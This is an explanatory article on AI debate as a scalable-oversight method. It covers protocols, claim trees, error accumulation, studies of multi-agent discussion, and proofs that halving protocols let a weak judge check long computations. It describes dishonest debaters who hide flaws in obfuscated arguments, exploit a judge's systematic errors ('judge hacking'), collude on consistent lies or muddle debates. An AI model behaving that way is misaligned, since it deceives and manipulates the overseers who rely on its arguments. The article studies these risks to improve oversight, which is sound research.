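# Logical rigour over long arguments in AI debate

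## How AI debate works and what rigour requires of it

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a human judge (or a weaker AI model standing in for one) decides which is right, and the winner receives a reward in training. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems more capable than the people supervising them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI.

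Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, rewarding answers that people rate highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely sounds good, which gets harder as the amount of work behind the answer grows. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science, where a reader of the finished paper cannot see most of the choices the agent made. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The full justification for a result of that size may run to hundreds or thousands of steps. Proponents of debate hope that a judge can rule on it soundly after reading very few of those steps.

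### The game

The two arguing systems are called debaters, and each earns its reward by convincing the judge. The protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, what they may say, and how the judge decides. In the simplest protocol of Irving and colleagues, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's gain is the other's loss. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the system can answer questions directly.

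"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. So the debate should continue until one debater resigns because it expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. A debater who switches answers halfway ("Wait, no...Hawaii!") loses, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

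AI debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false account consistent with every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to expose only one false part. Irving and colleagues give the example of two people debating a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice honestly says it shows a cat and points to the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed it shows a dog, so he must call the eye a blade of grass and then explain why there is no green above or below it. The rules also make refutation easier, because a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, whereas in competitive debating a speaker loses marks for leaving any point unanswered.

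If the claim holds, honesty is the best way to win, so a system trained to win learns to be honest. The 2018 paper presents the claim as an unproven hypothesis to be tested in each setting. It also addresses the worry that training a system to be convincing could teach it to deceive. The only protection it offers is the opponent, who gains by pointing out the deception.

Language models of the time could not hold such an exchange, so the paper's experiment instead used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The researchers had first trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, one debater named the true digit, the other committed in advance to a false one,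 and they took turns revealing pixels. The true digit won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the second debater did not have to commit in advance, the figures were 74.4% and 59.7%.

That is a large gain for a judge who sees so little. Commitment also made a difference, because a liar who can adapt the story is much harder to catch. But the debates were only four or six moves long, a search algorithm chose the moves, and no move could be false, because each one revealed a pixel's actual value. The experiment tested the selection of evidence, so it gives no information about arguments in which one step depends on another.

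### The claim tree

Theoretical work on longer arguments represents each one as a claim tree. The main claim is supported by sub-claims, which have their own sub-claims, down to the leaves, which are claims the judge can check directly. Suppose an AI agent has studied a city's schools and reports that free breakfasts raised attendance. Alice defends the report with three sub-claims, each supported by three more.

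| Sub-claim | Claims that support it |
|---|---|
| A. The attendance data are accurate | A1. Schools took the register daily. A2. The agent loaded the complete file. A3. The agent removed duplicate entries. |
| B. The analysis is correct | B1. The agent chose the comparison schools before it saw any results. B2. The program computes the averages correctly. B3. The figure in the report matches the program's output. |
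| C. Nothing else explains the rise | C1. Bus routes stayed the same. C2. School catchment areas stayed the same. C3. The definition of an absence stayed the same. |

Bob suspects that the agent picked comparison schools that would make the results look good, so he challenges B. Alice defends B by setting out B1, B2 and B3, and Bob challenges B1. The judge opens the project log and compares the date when the agent chose the schools with the date when it first saw results. If the agent chose the schools after seeing results, B1 is false, so B fails and the report no longer supports the main claim. The judge has checked only one of the nine leaves.

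Now suppose that the dates are in order. Alice wins, although nobody has shown the judge the other eight leaves. The verdict relies on the inference that Bob, who wanted to win, would have attacked a weaker spot if there had been one. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, in which the best opening move depends on a tree of possible games far too large to examine, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good. But one path down the tree is good evidence about the whole only if the player who chose the path was able to find the weak spot. If Bob is a poor debater, Alice's win shows very little.

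*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer exchange about a large change to a piece of software. The reviewing debater claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater traces the function step by step. The reviewer picks the step that calls a library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge looks up the version number without needing to understand the rest of the code.

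The size of such a tree depends on its depth d, the number of levels from the main claim down to the leaves, and its width q, the number of sub-claims into which each claim splits. A full tree has q^d leaves, so the school report's tree has 3² = 9, and a tree of width ten and depth six has a million. In that larger tree, the debaters would write out only sixty sub-claims (ten at each of six levels), and the judge would still check only one. A sequential argument can be handled the same way. Alice states what she had established by the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on the half he chose. Ten halvings reduce an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step. In theory, such procedures let a judge rule on questions far beyond what it could work out alone.

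Debaters also need an aggregation rule, which determines the truth of a claim from the truth of its sub-claims. The school example used "all must hold". Li and colleagues discuss a looser rule, in which a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice then declares whether each paper passes, and she loses if the debate settles on a paper she declared wrongly. One false sub-claim at any level makes the main claim fail under "all must hold", but not under a majority rule with a comfortable margin. For cases built from many pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

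Some arguments will be too deep to settle in the number of turns available. Under the 2018 proposal, a debater would say so and then defend that claim. For example, Alice claims that 100 moves cannot settle the question and plays to delay, and Bob refutes her if he can settle it within the 100. The judge should reward a plea of ignorance that survives this test. This requires a balance, because a debate in which pleading ignorance always wins is useless. According to the paper, experimenters could detect only some of the ways of getting the balance wrong.

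### Consultancy, and discussions among models

To find out whether an opponent contributes anything, experimenters need a condition without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual choice, consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer, the judge asks questions, and nobody argues back. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half, so a judge who learned nothing would score 50%. They also give the consultant twice the space, so that each round has as much text as a round of debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a single model tries to persuade a person who cannot check it. In their trial, sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and judges who had not read the short story in question were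 right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy also resembles everyday use, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But models in everyday use aren't assigned to defend a false answer half the time, and that assignment may make debate look better than it would against a consultant who was free to be honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops forced advocacy for this reason. With or without it, debate's lead over consultancy measures what an opponent adds at a given length. A judge can pick the right answer more often even if some steps in the argument for it are invalid.

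Much research on "multi-agent debate" studies a different process, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and after a few rounds agree or take a vote. In an early example, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), copies of a model almost always converged on one answer. This process has no weaker judge to decide between the models, and no reward for showing a judge a faulty step.

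Most of the benefit of discussion among models seems to come from pooling their answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared discussions among five models with a plain vote on the models' first answers, across seven benchmarks. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of discussion 73.8%, and the plain vote 76.9%. They also proved that if each model only adds its peers' answers to its own evidence, its expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. These results are a good reason to doubt that discussion improves on voting, but they have little bearing on judged debate, where the gain is supposed to come from an adversary who exposes a particular mistake.

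*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) comes closer to an objection. It models debaters who compete before a judge, concludes that their incentives lead them to send uninformative messages, and proposes rewarding them for cooperation instead. Irving and colleagues expect competition to have the opposite effect. They had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but worried that, with no independent measure of honesty, the two could collude on a consistent set of lies. Which view is right depends on whether a judge can recognise a successful refutation, and only experiments can settle that.

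### Three requirements

In a rigorous argument, every step is correct and the conclusion follows from the steps. A judge who checks one leaf does not directly confirm either. Debate can therefore preserve the rigour of a long argument only if it meets three requirements, and it can fail any one of them while meeting the others.

The debaters must be able to state every step in a form that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues concede that human reasoning routinely relies on concepts nobody knows how to formalise. Buhl and colleagues add that people learn some truths only by seeing many examples. A researcher may be right about which project is promising, for instance, even if no deductive argument can defend that judgement. Leaving a true claim undefended is a loss, but a fairly safe one. They worry more about false claims that break down into acceptable pieces. A debater could define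 a term differently in different branches. If "attendance" meant enrolled pupils under A and pupils present under C, each leaf of the school report might pass inspection even though the report as a whole proved nothing, and a judge who saw only one leaf would not notice.

A debater must also be able to find a flaw anywhere in the tree and lead the judge to it with a feasible amount of work. Bob can check every leaf in a tree of nine but not in a tree of a million, and knowing that the main claim is false doesn't tell him where to look. He has to choose the right branch at every level, and one wrong choice takes the debate into a sound part of the tree, where Alice can win by telling the truth. If a tree of width ten and depth six contains one false leaf, Bob has a one in a million chance of reaching it by guessing. A dishonest Alice can deliberately create this problem with an obfuscated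 argument, which both debaters can tell is wrong although neither can find the faulty step.

Finally, the judge must decide correctly based on what the debaters show. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one inference, which a person with basic logic might check without knowing what the words mean. Alice can't move on to a different lemma, because she has said this was the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about judging this way, and the unease is justified, because a debater might slip in an inference that looks logical but isn't. People also tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. A judge may also be able to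 follow any three consecutive statements of a hundred-statement debate and still lose track of the whole.

Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out over training and systematic errors to remain. A debater can learn to win by exploiting the systematic errors, which is known as judge hacking. They count good human judgement among the hardest parts of their scheme to secure. Experimenters can easily measure one symptom of trouble by asking the judge for an opinion after every statement. If the last few statements still swing that opinion from side to side, the debate has not settled the question.

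## How errors accumulate in long reasoning and long exchanges

One wrong step can invalidate a long argument, and the chance of making one grows quickly with the argument's length. Suppose each step is correct with probability p, errors occur independently, and the conclusion depends on every step. An argument of n steps then has no errors with probability p^n. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 0.37.

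If one step in a hundred is wrong, a checker that catches and corrects 90% of the errors leaves one wrong step in a thousand. A 100-step argument is then sound with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.90. At 1,000 steps the probability falls to 0.37, about the same as for 100 steps without the checker, because a tenfold cut in the error rate allows only a tenfold increase in length at the same reliability.

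| Chance that a step is wrong | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps. A system that is right with probability p at each step can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. For s = 50%, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. They are optimistic because an improvement that looks trivial on short tasks can multiply the length of task a model can finish. But the same formula means that a 90% chance of getting 1,000 steps all right requires an error rate of only about one in 9,500 per step.

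This affects honest debaters as much as liars. If Alice makes an error in 1% of her steps, a 1,000-step argument for a true claim will contain about ten errors. Under the "all must hold" rule, Bob needs only one of them to win. The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that the checker never rejects a correct step. If it wrongly rejected 1% of correct steps, it would raise about ten false alarms in that argument, in addition to catching the nine real errors.

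### Errors that depend on one another

The formula assumes errors are independent, but real errors often come in clumps. Suppose 100 arguments of 100 steps each contain 100 wrong steps in total, an average error rate of 1%. If the wrong steps fall at random, about 37 of the arguments have none. If they are concentrated in ten arguments, with ten in each, the other 90 have none.

A language model's errors may cluster because the model bases each step on its earlier ones, including any mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a recurrence in which every earlier error slightly raises the chance of another. If q is the probability that a step fails when everything before it is right, and c is the strength of the carry-over, step t fails with probability about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the failure rate reaches 2.6% by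 step 50. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

Clustered errors should help a critic by giving him more wrong steps to challenge, but many of the later errors will be inherited. Step 40 may follow from step 39 and be wrong only because step 12 was. Bob then still has to find the one original error, at step 12, because Alice can truthfully defend the inference at step 40.

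The risk of error may also vary between tokens (words or parts of words). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most tokens in a model's output are nearly safe, because grammar and context settle them, and that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens. Its formula gives the two groups separate error rates. If 50 tokens in 1,000 are key and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, while the rest never fail, the whole text is right with probability 0.61, compared with 0.00004 if all 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of being wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) rejects the assumption that errors are independent, because a model processes every token with the same fixed machinery, so its small internal errors tend to build up together.

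Some errors can also be repaired. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) had models split a problem into parts, solve the parts and merge the results. Errors in the parts often spoiled the final answer, but the merging step sometimes recovered from them. The experts who labelled proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly distinguished the first fatal error, which invalidates the proof, from local errors that a reader could repair. So p^n is the probability of an argument with no errors, and the conclusion may well be right more often than that.

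Voting on each step can keep the chance of an error-free run well above p^n, as long as the votes are independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that samples answers to each small step until one answer leads by k votes. The lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If a model is right 90% of the time on each step and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a lead of five votes gives a better than 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. A lead of eight votes does the same for a million steps.

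But voting can't remove an error that most of the samples share. In *LEAD* (2026), the model o4-mini voted 32 times on each step of a puzzle about jumping checkers. It still could not reliably work out the position that followed from a given move, and this one weakness limited its results on the whole puzzle. Critics have the same problem. Two independent critics that each catch 90% of errors will together catch 99%, but two that miss the same errors will still catch only 90%.

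### Accuracy measured against length

Sinha and colleagues measured how long models can keep carrying out a simple task. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the experimenters supplied both the knowledge and the plan, any failure had to come from carrying out the plan.

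All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

The researchers then edited the record of a model's own earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after an error-free record, so length alone does some harm. Errors in the record lowered it further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. Only Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering maintained their accuracy even when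 every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each model could get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps, which is accurate enough for the lengths that matter in debate. But addition is a relatively easy test, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in batches. The steps of a proof are harder, and there is much less scope to reorder or batch them.

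*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Models had to transform a small grid, update seven variables, or track alliances and rivalries among ten parties, where each new tie implies others. The chains ran from 5 to 50 steps, with 40 trials per model at each length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the variables. Its fitted accuracy of 98.7% per step predicts 52% success at 50 steps, and it scored 55%.

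The other two tasks follow the formula less well, although Chapra and colleagues report that it fits all three. On the grid task, Claude's fitted per-step accuracy of 92.9% predicts 48% success at ten steps and 3% at fifty, but Claude scored 25% and 10%. On the alliance task, Claude's score fell from 35% at five steps to 5% at ten, and the five models together failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts. In that task, misreading one tie causes errors about everyone connected to it. Chapra and colleagues also call p^n optimistic, because an error corrupts whatever comes after it. That worry seems misplaced when success requires every step to be correct, because the chain has already failed at its first error.

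Even for one model, p varies a lot with the structure of the task, so an error rate from one kind of argument is a poor guide to another. None of the five models was a reasoning model, and the results of Sinha and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model would last longer before failing.

Chapra and colleagues also compared the models' working with the correct working. They found a wrong step in the working for 14.5% of all correct final answers, and for more than half of Claude's few correct answers on the alliances. Debate experiments that score only the judge's final answer will miss such faults.

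### Finding the first wrong step

A debater also has to find errors in someone else's argument. In the usual test, which *FaithSieve* (2026) sets out formally, a system reads a proof in numbered steps and either accepts it or names the first wrong step. The system can get credit either just for noticing that a proof is wrong or only for naming the exact step, which a debater needs to do.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 80 demanding problems from recent competitions. Three leading models of the time wrote 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total, about nine per solution, and mathematicians marked every step. They rejected 42%, including steps that built on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. By comparison, GPT-5 made one error in 10,000 on simple sums.

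The researchers then tested 29 models as checkers. They averaged each checker's success rate on sound solutions with its success rate on flawed ones, so a checker that accepted everything would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 90% at telling sound solutions from flawed ones. It scored 71% when asked directly for the first wrong step, and 77% when it had to mark every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected. The gap between 90% and 77% comes entirely from flawed solutions, and implies that on about a quarter of them, GPT-5 correctly rejected the solution but pointed to the wrong place. This is a small-scale version of the problem with obfuscated arguments, in solutions of only about nine steps.

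Weaker checkers mostly failed by approving nearly everything. One accepted a general claim that the solution had shown for only a single value. Success on easier material did not carry over to this benchmark, where a specialised step-scoring model that had scored 78 on an older one scored 37. Letting a model reason for longer helped a good deal, but taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements by the same model did not, as one would expect if its judgements share the same errors.

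Some of the results support debate. The three models that wrote the solutions were generally better at marking their own steps than at writing correct ones, which fits the idea that finding a flaw is easier than avoiding one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own work than in the other two models' work. This is a concern for debates between two copies of a model, because each copy is likely to miss the same errors as the other.

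Human markers, who had official solutions to refer to, spent over 500 hours on the benchmark, or about 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of review. At that rate, marking a 1,000-step argument would take about 270 hours. The benchmark does not measure how often a person working alone would find the first wrong step, because the human marks served as the answer key.

In harder mathematics, checking one step at a time can also fail because the checker lacks knowledge of the field. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checker on 21 research-grade proofs that experts had already classified as valid or invalid. The invalid proofs that caused trouble used mathematical claims that the model did not know were false, in arguments that looked rigorous. The checker also failed to verify three valid proofs because the model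 did not know the field's conventions. A judge who followed the logic perfectly but lacked the same knowledge would have had the same trouble. Other work, such as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), rewrites proofs into separate blocks before checking them.

All this evidence comes from short proofs or small samples. Nobody in these studies measured how well a model finds one bad step among a thousand. A debater who searches a 1,024-step argument by repeatedly halving it must choose the correct half ten times. If each choice is right 90% of the time, the search ends at the faulty step only about 35% of the time.

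### Discussion without a judge

Most of the evidence on whether models can correct one another's errors through discussion without a judge is discouraging, though it covers only short exchanges, typically of two to seven rounds.

Choi and colleagues, who found that plain voting did better than discussion, also varied the number of rounds. When every model could read every other's answers, the average accuracy of the Qwen groups fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. Groups of a small Llama model fell from 69.3% to 67.9% and then 67.6%, compared with 72.4% for a vote without discussion. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) likewise found that extra rounds did little for accuracy. Adding models generally helped, and going from two to six raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 53.4% to 56.6%.

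Voting helps because different models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If discussion makes them all agree, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though no individual model has got worse. This may well explain why the group's result declined in Choi and colleagues' experiments while individual accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured the effect directly and found that repeated communication left three models with little independence. Even so, discussion beat the initial vote by about one percentage point with two of the three model families it tested, so a decline is not inevitable.

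Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied groups of three models, often of unequal ability, over two rounds of discussion. On common-sense questions, all ten combinations did worse after discussion than in a vote beforehand. The largest loss came on a general knowledge test, where a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics, six of the ten combinations improved. Perhaps calculations are easier to check than claims about common sense, though the study did not test this.

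Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other model in the group shared it, which looks like conformity. Wynn and colleagues told the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not help. Their standard instructions may have encouraged the problem by directing each model to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice".

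Language models can change their answers without social pressure. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) took 1,040 questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without seeing any other answer. About 37% of the answers changed. Studies that attribute every change after a discussion to social pressure will therefore overstate its effect.

However, some of the pressure is real, and models can yield to it without being convinced. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used models' internal activity to estimate which answer each one favoured, and found that models that had given in to a majority still represented their original answer. In free discussion, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers fell to 30% and was then 44% in later rounds, while the accuracy of the answers inferred from its internal activity stayed at 66% to 69%. Three other models showed no comparable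 gap.

Groups also lose right answers they already have. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), groups of Ministral, a small model, scored 27.7% on hard arithmetic problems in the first round, 18.3% in the second and 20.7% in the third. The researchers looked at 100 problems that the model could solve by correcting itself alone but that the group got wrong. In 96 of them, at least one member had the right answer in the first round, and in 56 a majority did.

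Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, ran the longest discussions, with three models over seven turns on ten tasks. In 99% of cases the models first agreed within two turns, so most of the discussion took place after the question seemed settled. On a set of difficult knowledge questions, 8.7% of discussions ended with a worse answer than they had after the first turn, and 4.0% with a better one. On translation, 70% ended with a worse answer and 13% with a better one. Discussions often failed to recover once an answer had got worse, and on questions that needed several steps of reasoning, only 18.5% of them recovered.

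Becker and colleagues call this problem drift, and they count any fall in the score as drift, even if the models have not forgotten the question. To look for causes, eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting discussions. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45, a lack of clarity in 43, failure to stick to the task in 35 and logical errors in 28. Typically, the models seem to run out of things to say, repeat themselves, and then make needless changes to a good answer. The set-up probably contributed, because each model could see only the previous turn and the solution the group had last voted for.

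Drift was hard to detect without knowing the right answers. A model used to detect it caught 57% of cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Replacing the turns it flagged reduced the average loss of accuracy over seven turns from 4.65 to 2.59 points.

A long discussion is a sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the quarter of discussions that ended after one round were right about 90% of the time, and longer ones about 45%. The extra rounds may not have caused the errors, since harder questions take longer to settle. The longer discussions still produced 61% of all the correct answers.

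### What carries over to judged debate

Conformity between the debaters should matter less when there is a judge. A debater trained to win has a reason to hold its position, and with one debater on each side there is no majority to join. The models in these discussions were not trained to win. Wynn and colleagues only described a payoff in the instructions, which is a much weaker incentive than rewarding a model over thousands of debates. So a fall in accuracy over five rounds of friendly discussion is weak evidence that five rounds of judged debate would do harm.

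The pressure may fall on the judge instead. A language model judge could abandon a correct view because a debater has argued confidently against it, much as the models in these groups did. Choi and colleagues ran a variant in which, whenever a model reached the right answer, they fixed that answer for the rest of the discussion. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% in the ordinary version. Part of the gain is luck, because each round gives a model that is still wrong another chance to hit on the right answer. But a judge that could recognise a right answer and stick to it might achieve some of the remaining gain.

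If both debaters are copies of one model, they share its blind spots. When neither can see that a step is wrong, neither will challenge it, however large the reward for doing so.

Debates can also become repetitive and muddled, and a debater with a weak case has a motive to make them so. A judge who can no longer tell which point is in dispute may decide on the debaters' style or confidence instead. The models in the discussions that Becker and colleagues studied had no such motive.

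## Proofs that a short debate can check a long computation

Discussions among models can drift because no rule makes them narrow the dispute. In the halving protocol, each exchange halves the stretch of argument still in dispute until one step is left. If fixed rules determine each step from the ones before it, theorists can prove that a judge who checks that one step will reach the right verdict. These proofs hold for computations of any length, but they don't cover arguments in ordinary language.

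### Halving a million steps

Suppose a program goes through 2^20 (1,048,576) payments and keeps a running balance. Alice reports a final balance that is £100 too high because she entered payment 700,000 as £100 more than it was. Bob has run the program himself and disputes her figure. The judge can add two numbers but doesn't have time to add a million.

Alice must first state the balance at the midpoint, after payment 524,288. It matches Bob's record, so the error comes later, and Bob picks the second half. Alice then states the balance at the midpoint of that half. It is £100 too high, so Bob picks the payments between the two midpoints. They repeat this for 20 rounds.

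| Round | Payments in dispute | Midpoint | Alice's balance at the midpoint | Half that Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | Correct | Second |
| 2 | 524,289 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | £100 too high | First |
| 3 | 524,289 to 786,432 | 655,360 | Correct | Second |
| 4 | 655,361 to 786,432 | 720,896 | £100 too high | First |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 to 700,000 | 699,999 | Correct | Second |

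Only payment 700,000 is now in dispute. Both debaters accept the balance before it, and Alice has committed to a balance after it. The judge looks up the payment, does one addition and finds that Alice's figure is wrong.

Alice can't save a false claim by changing the balances she states at the midpoints. If she states a correct balance, the second half leads from a correct balance to a false one, so it must contain an error. If she states a false balance, the first half must contain an error for the same reason. Either way, Bob can name a faulty half. The protocol is therefore sound, meaning that an honest opponent can defeat a false claim. It is also complete, meaning that an honest debater can defend a true one. If Alice's final balance is right and she answers truthfully, both halves are correct in every round, and Bob loses whichever he names.

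Soundness requires Bob to choose correctly all 20 times. He can do this reliably with a program, because he can rerun it and compare the balances.

The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps adds one round, so a billion steps take about 30 rounds and a trillion take about 40. The judge reads one midpoint per round and checks only one step at the end, however long the computation is.

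*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) sets out a general version of the protocol, with a proof. In this version, Alice has to state the program's whole configuration at each midpoint, meaning everything it holds in memory. If the configuration has size S and the computation takes T steps, the judge's work grows as S log T, so it rises in proportion to memory but only logarithmically with the number of steps. The running balance is a single number, so S is tiny. If a program used gigabytes of memory, the judge would have gigabytes to read in every round.

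Debaters can also use fewer rounds if they state more in each. *BitVMX* (2024), a design for settling disputes about programs on the Bitcoin network, splits the disputed stretch into n parts each round, so l rounds cover n^l steps. With 16 parts, five rounds are enough for the million payments, but Alice must state 15 balances per round, or 75 in total instead of 20.

### Every problem in PSPACE

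In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues asked which questions a debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then studied how the range of questions the judge can decide grows with the number of statements in the debate.

A judge who hears no statements can answer only the questions it could work out alone, which form the class P. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose answers have a short proof that it can check, which form the class NP. If Bob may then reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a plan to which nobody has a good objection?" Each further statement allows another layer of objections. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question,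 the judge can settle the questions in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The halving protocol shows why the limit is on memory and not on time. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, about 1.3 × 10^30. If it ran for more steps than that, it would repeat a state and loop forever. So if it finishes, it takes at most 2^100 steps, and 100 halvings reduce the run to a single step. The judge reads about 100 midpoints of 100 bits each.

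The formal theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer within a polynomial number of statements. It follows almost immediately from a textbook result that any such problem can be written as the question of whether Alice has an opening move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has another move, and so on until the judge rules for her. PSPACE includes both perfect play in turn-limited Go and the simulation of a physical process for exponentially many steps.

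Counting is another example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to split her count at 500, giving two numbers that add up to 169. The true counts are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob says which. They keep splitting the range until it contains a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract. The same procedure works for numbers hundreds of digits long, where nobody could list the primes.

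Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The main difficulty is that the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and even an honest debater may need it. To defend a true claim about the 100-bit program, Alice might have to state its configuration after 2^99 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 20,000 years to get there. A dishonest debater could make up a configuration instantly. So the theorem does not establish that lying is harder than refuting a lie for real debaters.

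Sometimes the honest party cannot avoid a large amount of work. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) studied a judge who must choose the more accurate of two AI models with help from two competing parties. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer for one protein requires an expensive laboratory experiment. A protocol based on halving lets the judge choose correctly after at most one experiment, even when the models are almost equally good. But the honest party may have to do an exponential amount of work, and they prove that no general protocol with this precision can avoid this, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

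Irving and colleagues left open a separate problem with random steps. Suppose a simulation tosses a coin 1,000 times and Alice reports heads every time. The result is extremely unlikely, but any single toss could have come up heads. Halving fails because it leaves the judge with one toss to check, which gives no reason to object when the fault is in the sequence as a whole.

### Doubly-efficient debate

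Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed both problems in their paper, presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They call a debate doubly efficient if it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Let T be the number of steps needed to solve the problem without having to convince a judge. The honest debater may do work proportional to T log T, which is only slightly more than T. The judge may ask people only a fixed number of questions, however large T is. The honest debater must win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

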